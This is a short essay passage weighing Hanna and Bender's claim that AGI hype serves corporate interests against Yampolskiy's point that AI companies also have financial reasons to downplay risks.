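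They also reply that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other great threats to humanity, so work on AI risk indirectly helps with those too. This reply would only confirm Hanna and Bender's suspicions. It is close to Schmidt's reasoning about climate change, and accepting it would mean putting off present problems for the sake of a machine that may never exist.

Hanna and Bender's account of motives is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. A company may talk about AGI to attract investors and still be building something dangerous. Yampolskiy points out that AI companies also have a financial reason to play down the risks, as tobacco companies did with cigarettes. An executive who promises AGI next year and tells legislators that no new rules are needed may have the same financial motive for both statements.
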